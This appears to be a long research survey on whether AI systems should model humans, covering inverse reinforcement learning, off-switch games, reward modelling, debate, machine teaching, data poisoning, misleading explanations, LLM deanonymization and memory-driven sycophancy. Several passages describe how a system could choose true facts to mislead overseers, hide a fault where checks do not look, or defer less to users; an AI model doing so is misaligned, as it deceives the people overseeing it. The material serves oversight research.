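*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that assuming the wrong level of randomness only rescales the inferred reward. This doesn't matter if the system only ranks one person's options, because the tram still comes out ahead. But it can change the result when the system weighs one person's wants against another's. Suppose a second commuter takes the bus on 82% of days, which makes the bus worth about 1.5 more to him than the tram when β is 1. If the system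 adds the two commuters' rewards, the bus wins by 0.5 when both have a β of 1, but the tram wins by 0.5 if the first commuter's β is actually 0.5.

Systematic errors do more damage than random ones. A woman who takes the slow bus every day because she doesn't know about the express will seem to prefer the slow bus, and another month of data will only make the system more confident. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that even the Boltzmann model assumes people estimate the value of every option perfectly, which they cannot do. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β between comparisons to give less weight to choices that a bias has probably distorted. Developers would then need to know when people are biased, which takes a more detailed human model than a single fixed β.

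### Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system cannot learn both what people want and their biases from their behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the actions, and for any reward, some planner would produce those actions.

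For example, the commuter might want nothing and follow a fixed routine. She might want to do exactly what she does at each moment, and succeed every time. Or she might want to avoid everything she does, and always fail. All three accounts predict the same journeys, so observing more journeys cannot show which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not solve this problem, because the three absurd accounts are among the simplest available. A realistic account, with ordinary human wants and failings, is more complicated. For every realistic account, there is also one of about the same complexity in which the person wants the opposite. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the rest, because an explanation's simplicity depends on the language it is written in, and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

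The system therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which it cannot get from observation alone. One such assumption might be that people who curse after missing a train wanted to catch it. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that, despite their theorem, current inverse reinforcement learning methods do well on many well-specified problems. But the methods succeed because somebody has built in a reasonable view of how people act on what they want.

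The result matters for developers who would allow a system behavioural models but not psychological ones. A behavioural model could predict every journey in the city without representing what any passenger wants. Its predictions may be enough to decide how many trains to run, but not whether passengers would be better off with a different network.

### Assistance games and the off switch

In an assistance game, the AI system contains a model of the human. Emmons and colleagues explain that the person and the AI share one reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the AI has to learn it from her. If she chooses based only on immediate results, the AI may have a reason to hide information from her to find out what she prefers, much as someone might cover the price tags to see which coat a friend likes. It no longer has this reason if she can tell it her preferences.

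Researchers like assistance games partly because they give an AI a reason to let people switch it off. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an AI can act, shut itself down, or wait for a person to decide. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +4 or −4 to the person, and only she knows which. Acting and shutting down are both worth 0 on average. Waiting is worth 2 on average, because she will allow the good action and stop the bad one. The AI defers to her because it predicts that she will decide well.

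Garber, Subramani and colleagues show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that this can fail when the AI knows something the person does not. In their example, a user asks an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether it has written legacy or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs.

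| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, since running unknown code is worth −1 to her on average. A user with version 2.0 should agree, since it is worth 2. The average value is then 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the user can infer that any code she is asked about is modern, and the average rises to 1.75. So the best policy is sometimes to act without asking the user, even though she is rational and the AI shares her goals. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information makes the AI defer less.

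Such a guarantee is therefore only as reliable as its assumptions about what the person knows and how she decides. A developer who leaves human models out of a system loses the guarantee, but that may be a smaller loss than the original game suggested.

### Reward models and what evaluators believe

In reward modelling, the model of humans is part of the training setup, where it predicts ratings. The formula for comparing two clips of the robot hand was the Boltzmann rule with β equal to 1, so reward modelling has the same difficulties. Researchers often do not check how well the rule fits. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), most major papers on human feedback training do not report how often their raters agreed.

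Ratings also depend on what raters believe. In a study with human participants, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that changing people's beliefs about a system's abilities changed which of its actions they preferred. For instance, someone who thinks a robot walks steadily might prefer that it take the short path along a cliff, while someone who has seen it stumble would prefer a longer route away from the edge.

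Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose using raters' beliefs about what an AI is doing to correct distortions in their ratings. When a rater approved of the robot hand that only seemed to grasp, ordinary training treated her approval as a reward for placing the hand in front of the object. If the developers had known that she believed the robot was holding the object, they could have treated her approval as a reward for grasping.

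They assume that people judge an AI's work by its features and add up how much they like each one:

$$\text{true value} = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i \qquad \text{rating} = \sum_i \varepsilon_i R_i$$

Here *λᵢ* is how strongly feature *i* is really present, *εᵢ* is how strongly the rater believes it is present, and *Rᵢ* is how much she likes it. If the developers know the ratings and the beliefs, they can often solve for *R* and then work out the true value.

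Lang and Forré give the example of a child, Alice, who rates four stories. The numbers under each feature show how much of that feature she finds in each story.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 have the same two features in different amounts, so their ratings together show that Alice values non-linear storytelling at 2 and moral lessons at −1. Story 1's rating then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3's gives 1 for scariness. The four ratings are enough to predict her rating of any other story, as long as these are the only features she cares about.

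The method can also correct for mistakes. Suppose a programmer gives a piece of code 2 points because she has overlooked a security hole. If she never notices a hole in any other code either, the developers cannot tell from her ratings how much she minds holes, and a system could even infer that she likes them. But if she gives −3 to otherwise identical code with a hole she does notice, the developers can work out that a hole lowers her rating by 5 points and correct the first rating from 2 to −3. They still have to know that she missed the first hole, and she has to notice every kind of fault at least sometimes.

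Nobody can list all the features that people care about, so Lang and Forré suggest extracting them from a large, capable AI model. To represent what an evaluator believes, developers might instruct the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version that may share the evaluator's blind spots. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they have not tested it. The psychological model of the evaluators would come from a system that already knows a great deal about people.

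### Iterated amplification and debate

In Christiano's iterated amplification, a person who cannot answer a hard question splits it into easier ones, gives these to AI assistants and combines their answers. Developers then train a new AI to produce the combined answer directly. Copies of this AI become the assistants for harder questions, and the process repeats. The AI learns how people break problems down, but it need not learn much about what people want or how to persuade them.

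In his 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant suggested that an ideal version would work almost as well with well-intentioned aliens in place of the people, at least for physics. A listener objected that the aliens would not understand English. Garrabrant replied that solving a physics problem requires no human values, while solving a social problem would require facts about society from some other source. He said he might be wrong about this.

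In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers, and a human judge decides which is more convincing. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes the theory that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle questions that would take far too long to work out alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that debate succeeds only if the judge systematically finds true arguments more persuasive than false ones, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists reliable human judgement among its key assumptions.

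Developers make these assumptions about people, but the debaters do not have to. Human models enter in two other ways. Because human judges are slow, developers may replace them with an AI that, as *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes, learns to predict human judgements. Training also rewards debaters for convincing the judge, and therefore for learning what the judge finds convincing.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether a judge that does not imitate people could take over the judging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Without adjusting for what the judges believed beforehand, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall was not quite statistically significant. Overall, debate helped humans correct their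 judgments but did not help weaker AI models do so, which suggests that human judges contribute something that weaker AI judges lack. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites 2025 work in which debate did better than the other methods tested, but every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

Some formal versions of debate rely much less on people. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes protocols in which an algorithm does the checking and needs only a few human judgements. In the paper's own method, a person does the checking, so the guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. If a false claim had a 30% chance of surviving each check, it would survive five independent checks only 0.24% of the time, but five checks would be no better than one if the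 person made the same mistake every time.

### How much information it takes to say what we want

In his 2019 reply to Kumar and Garrabrant, Shah gave a more general reason why useful systems need information about people. An AI could behave in an enormous number of ways, and only a few of them are what its developers want. Each bit of information halves the possibilities, so picking out *n* acceptable options from *N* takes

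$$\log_2 \frac{N}{n}$$

bits. Imagine that a transit system can produce about a million designs (2²⁰), of which 1,024 are acceptable, so finding those takes 10 bits. A program that checks whether the tunnels will stand up and the budget is sufficient might leave one design in 64, which supplies six bits. The other four concern where people want to go, what they can afford and what they will put up with, and that information has to come from people.

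Shah concluded that the most useful systems will be those that get the most information about what people want and interpret it correctly. Such systems would understand people well, perhaps without anyone designing them to. Withholding human models would therefore limit how useful a system could be.

He is surely right that the information has to come from somewhere, but not all of it has to come from a model of humans inside the system. Engineers designing train brakes put some of their knowledge of people into the task when they ask for the shortest stopping distance that won't throw passengers to the floor. The system receives a limit on deceleration, which contains very little information about how to persuade anyone. This works for brakes because engineers can write down most of what they want, but it works badly for an assistant that answers emails because nobody can write down in advance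 what makes a reply tactful. Even when a system does need a model of people, as the transit system does for its four missing bits, it can model the riders and not the panel.

### Scoring the answer and scoring the working

Developers can give a system results feedback, which scores only what it produces, or process feedback, which scores how it reasoned or worked. In 2021, Shah and Garrabrant discussed which of these gives a system more information about people.

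Shah first argued that whether a system needs a model of humans depends mostly on its task, and that developers could use iterated amplification to build a very capable physics system that knew little about people. He weakened this claim after Garrabrant pointed out that amplification requires people to oversee the system's reasoning whatever the task is. Results can be judged by standards that are fairly independent of people, such as whether a bridge stands, but there seems to be no neat standard of this kind for good reasoning, so feedback on reasoning also carries information about whoever gives it.

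He guessed that process feedback might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, but add only about 1% in a sales or marketing system. He said he had made up the factor of ten, but the comparison makes sense. If a physics system would otherwise have 100 units of information about people and a marketing system 100,000, process feedback would add 900 units to the first and 1,000 to the second. The amounts are similar, but the physics system started with far less. Garrabrant agreed that the marketing system would gain little information, though he suspected the feedback might still bring it somewhat closer to manipulation.

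Developers can run amplification or debate with feedback on results alone, but neither Shah nor Garrabrant was enthusiastic about this. Shah said that without feedback on the reasoning process, debate becomes an ordinary two-player contest, like the games AlphaZero played against itself to learn chess and Go. Omitting that feedback also brings back the risk that the system reasons in ways people cannot follow.

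Mathematics is a partial exception. A program can check every line of a formal proof, so developers can score the steps without relying on human judgment. However, the program does not check how the system found the proof or what else it was computing at the time.

### Methods that need no human model

Kumar and Garrabrant pointed to several safety methods that do not depend on human models. Shah replied that these methods seem to avoid human models only because they aim at safety alone, and that a system would still need human models to be useful. The table gives both sides of the argument for four of these methods.

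| Method | What it secures without a human model | What it leaves unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Formal specification | The output meets every written requirement | Everything the writers forgot or could not express |
| Automatic checker | Nobody's opinion affects the score | Whether a high score is what people need |
| Impact limit | The system changes little outside its task | Which changes matter, and which task is worth doing |
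| Interruptibility | The system does not learn to resist being stopped | When to stop it, and what it should do until then |

A formal specification states requirements precisely enough to prove that a system meets them. For example, engineers could prove that a signalling program never lets two trains onto the same stretch of track. A program that never lets any train move would also pass, so the engineers also need to require a working service and define what counts as one. Shah thought that tools with formal specifications might be the one real exception to his argument, but that their usefulness was limited.

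Automatic checkers are easier to apply to everyday work. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) proposes one for AI agents that work unattended for long periods. A separate process measures their progress using signals from outside systems rather than text written by a model. An agent repairing software could not earn credit by describing its repairs well, but someone must still choose signals that reflect what the software's users need.

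Impact limits penalize a system for changing the world more than its task requires. One reader of Kumar and Garrabrant's post doubted that such a measure could be independent of people. A robot moves countless air molecules by crossing a room but only a few pieces of china by knocking over a vase. To count the vase as the larger change, someone has to decide which differences matter, and people decide that by what they value. Another reader replied that the aim is to avoid particular dangers, not to achieve independence from people for its own sake. This seems the better standard, because a system would learn very little about how to deceive people from a list of things not to break.

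Shah worried instead that an impact limit strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would probably stop the system from doing anything. He argued that "change little" provides only a few bits of information, and that a system that treats it as a complete instruction will do nothing. People therefore have to specify the system's task in some other way and add the impact limit to it.

An interruptible system does not learn to avoid being stopped. In the off-switch game, the AI waits because it expects the user to decide well. Developers could instead try to train a system so that interruptions do not affect what it learns, which would not require it to predict anyone's decision. But the people in charge would still need to notice that something was wrong, and the user in the file-deletion example could not tell which kind of code she was about to run.

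These methods can also be worth adding to a system that does model people. A third reader gave the example of three safety measures, each of which works in 60% of accidents and is enough on its own to prevent harm. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, if they fail independently, but only 60% if they always fail together. An impact limit and a reward model would probably fail for different reasons, unless the developers had based both on the same mistaken idea of what people value.

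## Why teaching and persuading draw on the same knowledge

To explain a design well, a system has to predict what its overseers will conclude from the facts it shows them. The same ability lets it pick facts that lead them to a false conclusion. Developers who want explanations without that risk need to know whether any of the knowledge needed to explain well is useless for misleading people.

### Choosing examples for a learner

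Computer scientists study a simple version of this problem, which they call machine teaching. The teacher already knows the answer and looks for the cheapest set of examples from which a particular learner will work it out. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write the problem in a form close to this:

$$\min_{D}\; \text{Risk}(\hat\theta) + \eta\,\text{Cost}(D), \qquad \hat\theta = \text{Learn}(D)$$

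*D* is the set of examples, and θ̂ is the conclusion the learner draws from them. The risk measures how far this conclusion is from the one the teacher wants, the cost might be the number of examples, and η sets how much weight the cost gets. To solve the problem, the teacher has to know "Learn", the rule the learner uses to draw a conclusion from examples.

Suppose a tunnel stays dry only if its lining is at least 0.6 metres thick. The transit panel doesn't know this figure, so it estimates it from past tunnels by taking the midpoint between the thickest lining that leaked and the thinnest that stayed dry. If the system truthfully reports that a 0.595-metre lining leaked and a 0.605-metre lining stayed dry, the panel concludes that 0.6 metres is enough. If the system instead reports, also truthfully, that an unlined tunnel leaked and a 0.7-metre lining stayed dry, the panel concludes that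 0.35 metres is enough and may approve a tunnel that will leak.

The formula doesn't require the teacher's target to be true. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, applied the same idea to data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the data a machine learns from. The attacker takes the teacher's place, and the formula penalizes larger alterations because they are easier to notice. One example uses yearly records of how long Lake Mendota, in the American Midwest, stayed frozen from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the records falls by about 0.1 days a year, which indicates warming. Mei and Zhu calculated how an attacker could hide this trend. The attack with the smallest total change alters the figure for a single year.

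Mei and Zhu's attacker knows exactly how the victim learns, which they call a strong assumption. The tunnel example suggests that an honest teacher may need to know less. Any learner who accepts the facts about the 0.595- and 0.605-metre linings must put the threshold between them, whatever rule it uses. But the misleading pair leads the panel to 0.35 metres only if the panel takes the midpoint. A cautious panel that trusted only linings known to work would choose 0.7 metres and be safe. This is a point in favour of withholding human models, because a system without a model of how the panel reasons could still show it the two closest cases.

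Teaching someone the truth also sometimes depends on knowing the rule they use to learn from examples. Zhu and colleagues describe a learner that estimates the slope of a line but always shrinks its estimate towards zero, as a sceptical panel might discount what it hears. Suppose the true slope is 2, and one honest example leads this learner to conclude that it is 1. A teacher who knows the rule can teach the true slope fastest by lying, since the learner will conclude 2 if the teacher reports 4 instead of 2. A teacher who doesn't know the rule can give 20 honest examples, which bring the estimate to about 1.9.

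A system that doesn't know its reader can often compensate with more evidence. But a transit design involves thousands of facts, and giving a panel all of them wouldn't explain the design. Someone has to choose which facts to include, and they will choose better if they consider what the panel already knows.

### How people choose evidence for each other

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model human teaching in a similar way:

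$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

Here *h* is the idea the teacher wants to pass on, *d* is a possible set of examples, and α sets how strongly the teacher prefers the most convincing set. The teacher is more likely to choose examples that would make the learner more confident in *h*. The same formula also describes a deceiver choosing examples to convince the learner of a false *h*.

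To test the model, Shafto and colleagues showed 18 students rectangles on a screen and asked them to choose points that would help a learner guess where each one was. Adjusted for area, 87% of the points they placed inside a rectangle were in its corners, and 97% of those outside were in the nearest of three bands around it. Learners also behaved as the model predicted. Students tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners when told that a teacher had chosen the points, but not when they had picked the points themselves.

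People who trust a teacher can therefore learn more from the same evidence, but they are also easier to mislead. A panel that assumes the system has picked the two most informative tunnels has little reason to ask about any others.

Young children can choose evidence to teach or to persuade. In *Controlling the message* (Rhodes, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2015), 64 preschoolers saw a toy that spun when someone put certain blocks on it. Some children learned that every block worked, and others that only red ones did. Half the children then chose two blocks to teach a puppet the rule, and half chose two to trick it into believing the other rule. A red circle and a red square are the best evidence for "only red blocks work", whether or not that is true. Children reliably chose this pair to teach the rule when it was true and to trick the puppet when it was false. They did not reliably fool the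 puppet when the trick required false evidence, perhaps because they were unwilling to show it or didn't realize they could.

Not all teaching requires a psychological model, however. According to *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, some people reason about what a learner knows, while others use rules of thumb that take less effort. *The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching* (2026) argues that researchers have confused what teaching is for with how teachers do it, and notes that some animals teach by following simple rules. Deception doesn't always require a psychological model either, since the predatory firefly deceives its victim without one. Reasoning about the learner matters most when the learner's needs are unusual or change quickly.

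Language models seem to teach more like the people who reason about the learner. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave models the route a learner had taken through a network of points worth different rewards. The model could then reveal one connection to help the learner find a better route. Most models' choices best fitted those of an ideal teacher who works out which connections the learner doesn't know. This doesn't prove that the models reason that way, and Shafto and colleagues express a similar reservation about people.

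*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (2023) tested how well a language model could use knowledge of a weaker model to teach or mislead it. The weaker model learned more from explanations adapted to it than from generic ones, and deliberately misleading explanations could reduce its performance to chance.

### When explanations improve people's judgement

An explanation helps an overseer if it makes her more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using science and mathematics problems that their participants mostly could not solve. Each participant judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each kind of explanation.

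| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| The AI's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

The ratio is the same measure as the first factor in the odds formula for transit designs, which shows how well a panel tells good designs from bad. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and that only arguments on both sides improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support a milder conclusion, because the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers but increased their acceptance of right answers by more.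 People judged 53.8% of answers correctly without an explanation and between 56.2% and 60.4% with one. With about 200 judgements in each group, chance alone typically produces a difference of about five points, so the experiment provides little evidence about which kind of explanation is best.

Other research suggests that explanations increase people's trust more reliably than they improve accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate on average. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence rather than judging its content. In a small test reported in *LLM4Trust* (2026), however, explanations raised 20 volunteers' accuracy by 29% and their confidence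 by 25%.

AI tutors have produced better results. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring among 2,383 people practising for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The gains from AI tutoring were statistically equivalent to those from expert human tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google and the tutoring company Eedi with 165 pupils at British schools. Pupils supported by Google's model went on to solve 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had only human tutors. Companies with an interest in AI tutoring ran both experiments. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a wider review that AI tutors can improve learning under the right conditions, but that there is little evidence on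 whether pupils remember what they learn or can apply it elsewhere.

One likely reason for the difference is how these experiments measure success. A pupil has to solve new problems alone, so a tutor who only makes her feel that she understands will get poor results. A panel member who reads a report usually just approves or rejects it. Developers could instead ask her to predict, for example, how a flood would affect the tunnel, and compare her answer with a simulation. This would show whether she had understood the report, but it would not reveal faults that the simulation also missed.

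### Proposals for explaining without misleading

Developers could require the system to fill in a standard form. For the tunnel, it might have to list the closest past case on each side of the threshold, which would exclude the misleading pair. The developers would design the form using their own knowledge of how panels learn, so the system would not need any. But this works only for questions the developers foresaw. If the form also has a box for "main risks", the system still decides what goes in it, and training on the panel's approvals could teach it which entries get bad designs passed. A form with spaces for arguments for and against has the same problem, because the system can choose a weak argument against.

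When a program checks a system's proofs, knowing the panel does not help the system get a false one accepted, but the panel still has to understand what a proof establishes. A proof that a 0.4-metre lining will bear the weight above it is not evidence that the tunnel will stay dry, and a member who misses the difference may approve the tunnel anyway.

For reasoning that nobody can fully formalize, researchers have tried training a second AI model as the checker. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), one model solved school mathematics problems in two roles. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct and convincing solutions. In the "sneaky" role, it produced wrong solutions meant to get past a verifier, which was trained to catch them. The method made solutions easier to check but less often correct. The final model solved 60% of the problems, compared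 with 80% for a model trained only to be correct, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. The verifier also learns only from problems with known answers, and it only has to withstand provers of the same kind as the helpful one. A more capable system might find wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

If the panel can look up any past tunnel, it doesn't have to rely on the system's choice of examples. Suppose it has seen the misleading pair, and so knows only that the threshold is between 0 and 0.7 metres. It asks about a lining of 0.35 metres, which leaked, then one of about 0.53, which also leaked, and then one of about 0.61, which stayed dry. After these three questions, the midpoint of the possible range has moved from 0.35 to about 0.57. Zhu and colleagues note that a learner who asks questions this way needs about ten to locate a threshold on a scale from 0 to 1 to within 0.001,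 compared with about 1,000 examples picked at random.

This remedy doesn't require the system to model humans, and it works against mistakes as well as manipulation. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could check made them rely less on wrong ones. But people have to use the sources. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave an answer little support. Independent access also fails if the system supplies the records, or if the design is so new that no comparable tunnel exists.

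Developers could leave human models out of the system that designs the network and have another system, which understands people, explain the result. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built a small version for school mathematics. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker model could check them, without changing the answers. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A single model trained to be both correct and checkable was right on only 22.3%, though Kim and Lee suggest that it may also have done badly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

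These results show that developers can add explanations afterwards without making the answers worse, but not that the explanations are honest. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, even if its reasoning is entirely different. In the theoretical version of their game, when the solver is wrong, the faithful translator must trick the verifier into accepting the wrong answer. In practice, Kim and Lee changed the reward for such cases, which they could do only because they knew the right answers. They also did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

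In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, one AI model solved the problems and another acted as a separate explainer, writing arguments that the first model's answers were right. Participants said that 83% of these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the first model's own written reasoning. A panel may therefore find an invented account of a design clearer than the real one.

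Separation still has one advantage. A solver that knows nothing about the panel cannot deliberately choose a design whose faults will be easy to hide from it, so the explainer has to work with whatever faults the design has. However, if developers train the explainer on the panel's approval, it will learn to make those faults look acceptable. They could instead reward it when readers correctly answer questions about the design, using the solver's calculations to check the answers. Someone would have to write the questions, and the explainer would gain nothing by mentioning a fault that none of them covered.

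## Withholding facts about particular overseers, and what security practice suggests

Developers can give a system enough knowledge of people to explain its designs to them, without telling it who will check those designs or how. Arbital suggests roughly the opposite compromise for its genie, which would know little about people in general but somewhat more about its programmers' intentions.

The table shows what the transit system could do with each kind of knowledge.

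| Knowledge | Honest use | Use in hiding a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Riders' journeys and needs | Placing stations and planning timetables | Very little |
| People in general | Writing a report that someone who isn't an engineer can follow | Choosing charts that most readers will misread |
| Individual panel members | Answering the questions each member is likely to ask | Telling each member what she likes to hear |
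| How the panel checks designs | Supplying calculations in the form the panel needs | Putting the fault where nobody will look |

The honest uses in the last two rows are easy to replace. A member can ask her own questions, and a standard form can specify the calculations. If she always rejects stations without lifts, the developers can add lifts to the requirements without telling the system who wanted them.

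Information about the checks may be more dangerous for a system to have than information about the panel's members. If the panel recalculates passenger flows only at the ten busiest stations, a system with that information can hide a fault at the eleventh without modeling the members' psychology.

### What a system can infer from ordinary text

Deleting the members' names from the files may not keep the system from learning about them. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested whether language models could infer personal facts from what people write online. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the test used 520 Reddit profiles that people had labelled with eight attributes, including age, occupation, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time. The models did the work at about 1/100 of the cost and 1/240 of the time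 that people needed. Anonymizing the text did not prevent the inferences.

Newer systems can often go on to find the person's name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They summarized each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the result to an AI agent with web search. The agent named someone in 251 cases and was right in 226 of them, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile. These users had not tried to hide their identities, so they were probably easier to find than most.

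Another of their tests used material closer to a set of panel minutes, partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published with scientists about how they use AI. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent correctly identified nine and misidentified two, as far as Lermen and colleagues could tell by checking the matches themselves. They note that the agent relies on the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, but that the cost has changed.

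Identifying a panel member should be easier still, because there are few candidates. Picking one person out of the roughly 330 million in the United States takes about 28 bits of information (log₂ 330,000,000 ≈ 28.3), while picking one out of 200 senior transport officials takes fewer than eight. A member who mentions in the minutes that she trained as a hydrologist and once worked in Rotterdam has probably revealed enough to be identified. The word "rejected" without the minutes reveals far less, so developers who want to hide the panel should withhold the minutes as well as the names, and withhold web search if the task allows it.

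### What models represent about the person they are talking to

A system that talks to a panel member can also learn about her from the conversation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term "user model" for the inferences a language model makes about its user. In one exploratory test, an invented user mentioned liking the gym and lifting heavy weights, and the model had to fill in the user's gender in a Wikipedia-style information box. The researchers traced the answer to a set of neurons, some of them related to gender, but left a fuller study for later.

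Other researchers have used probes to look for models of the user. Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, had language models play users of a given age, gender, education or social status, and trained probes to read these attributes from the internal activity of LLaMa2Chat-13B. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), probes for users' demographic groups reached 100% accuracy, although some users had stated their group when they introduced themselves.

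*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on only the text of the conversations from Chen and colleagues, and they were almost as accurate as the probes. A probe's high accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model has inferred anything about its user.

| Attribute | Probe of internal activity | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
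| Social status | 97% | 96% |

The probes may therefore have detected little more than a record of the words. Chen and colleagues also used a second set of probes to steer the model's answers. This is a better test, because if changing a representation changes the answers, the model uses that representation.

The success of the wording classifiers is a problem for developers who want to withhold facts about overseers from a system, regardless of what the model represents. If a few messages reveal someone's education, deleting "education" from her profile withholds very little. Real people's traits are probably harder to infer than those of these role-played people, but a panel member who writes to the system every week provides far more text.

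### Stored memory and user profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that short profiles of invented users made models more sycophantic. Other researchers have tested conversation histories and the notes assistants keep between sessions.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Some answers drew on a student's full conversation history, and others on a memory profile that a model had distilled from it.

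| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversation history, in points | Change with memory profile, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile did far more harm than the conversations it came from. But the instructions given with the profile also told the models to personalize their answers, and Jain and colleagues suggest this may have mattered more than the facts about the user. The result for GPT 5.1 shows the effect is not inevitable.

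They also had two models explain political topics, and asked the students how closely each explanation matched their own views. Here the content of the history did matter, because explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer those views accurately. The shift in those cases was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with models that read the earlier chat directly. The memory systems made the models more sycophantic, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from the conversation. One possible reason is that notes leave out doubts. After a member spends an hour weighing trams against buses, the notes may contain only "prefers trams".

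*PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for long-term memory, separates three things a model may echo from a stored profile: the user's beliefs, identity and claimed expertise. Expertise seems the most relevant to a panel. If the file describes a member as a tunnel engineer, the system may defer to her about tunnels even when she is mistaken, which is when the panel most needs it to disagree.

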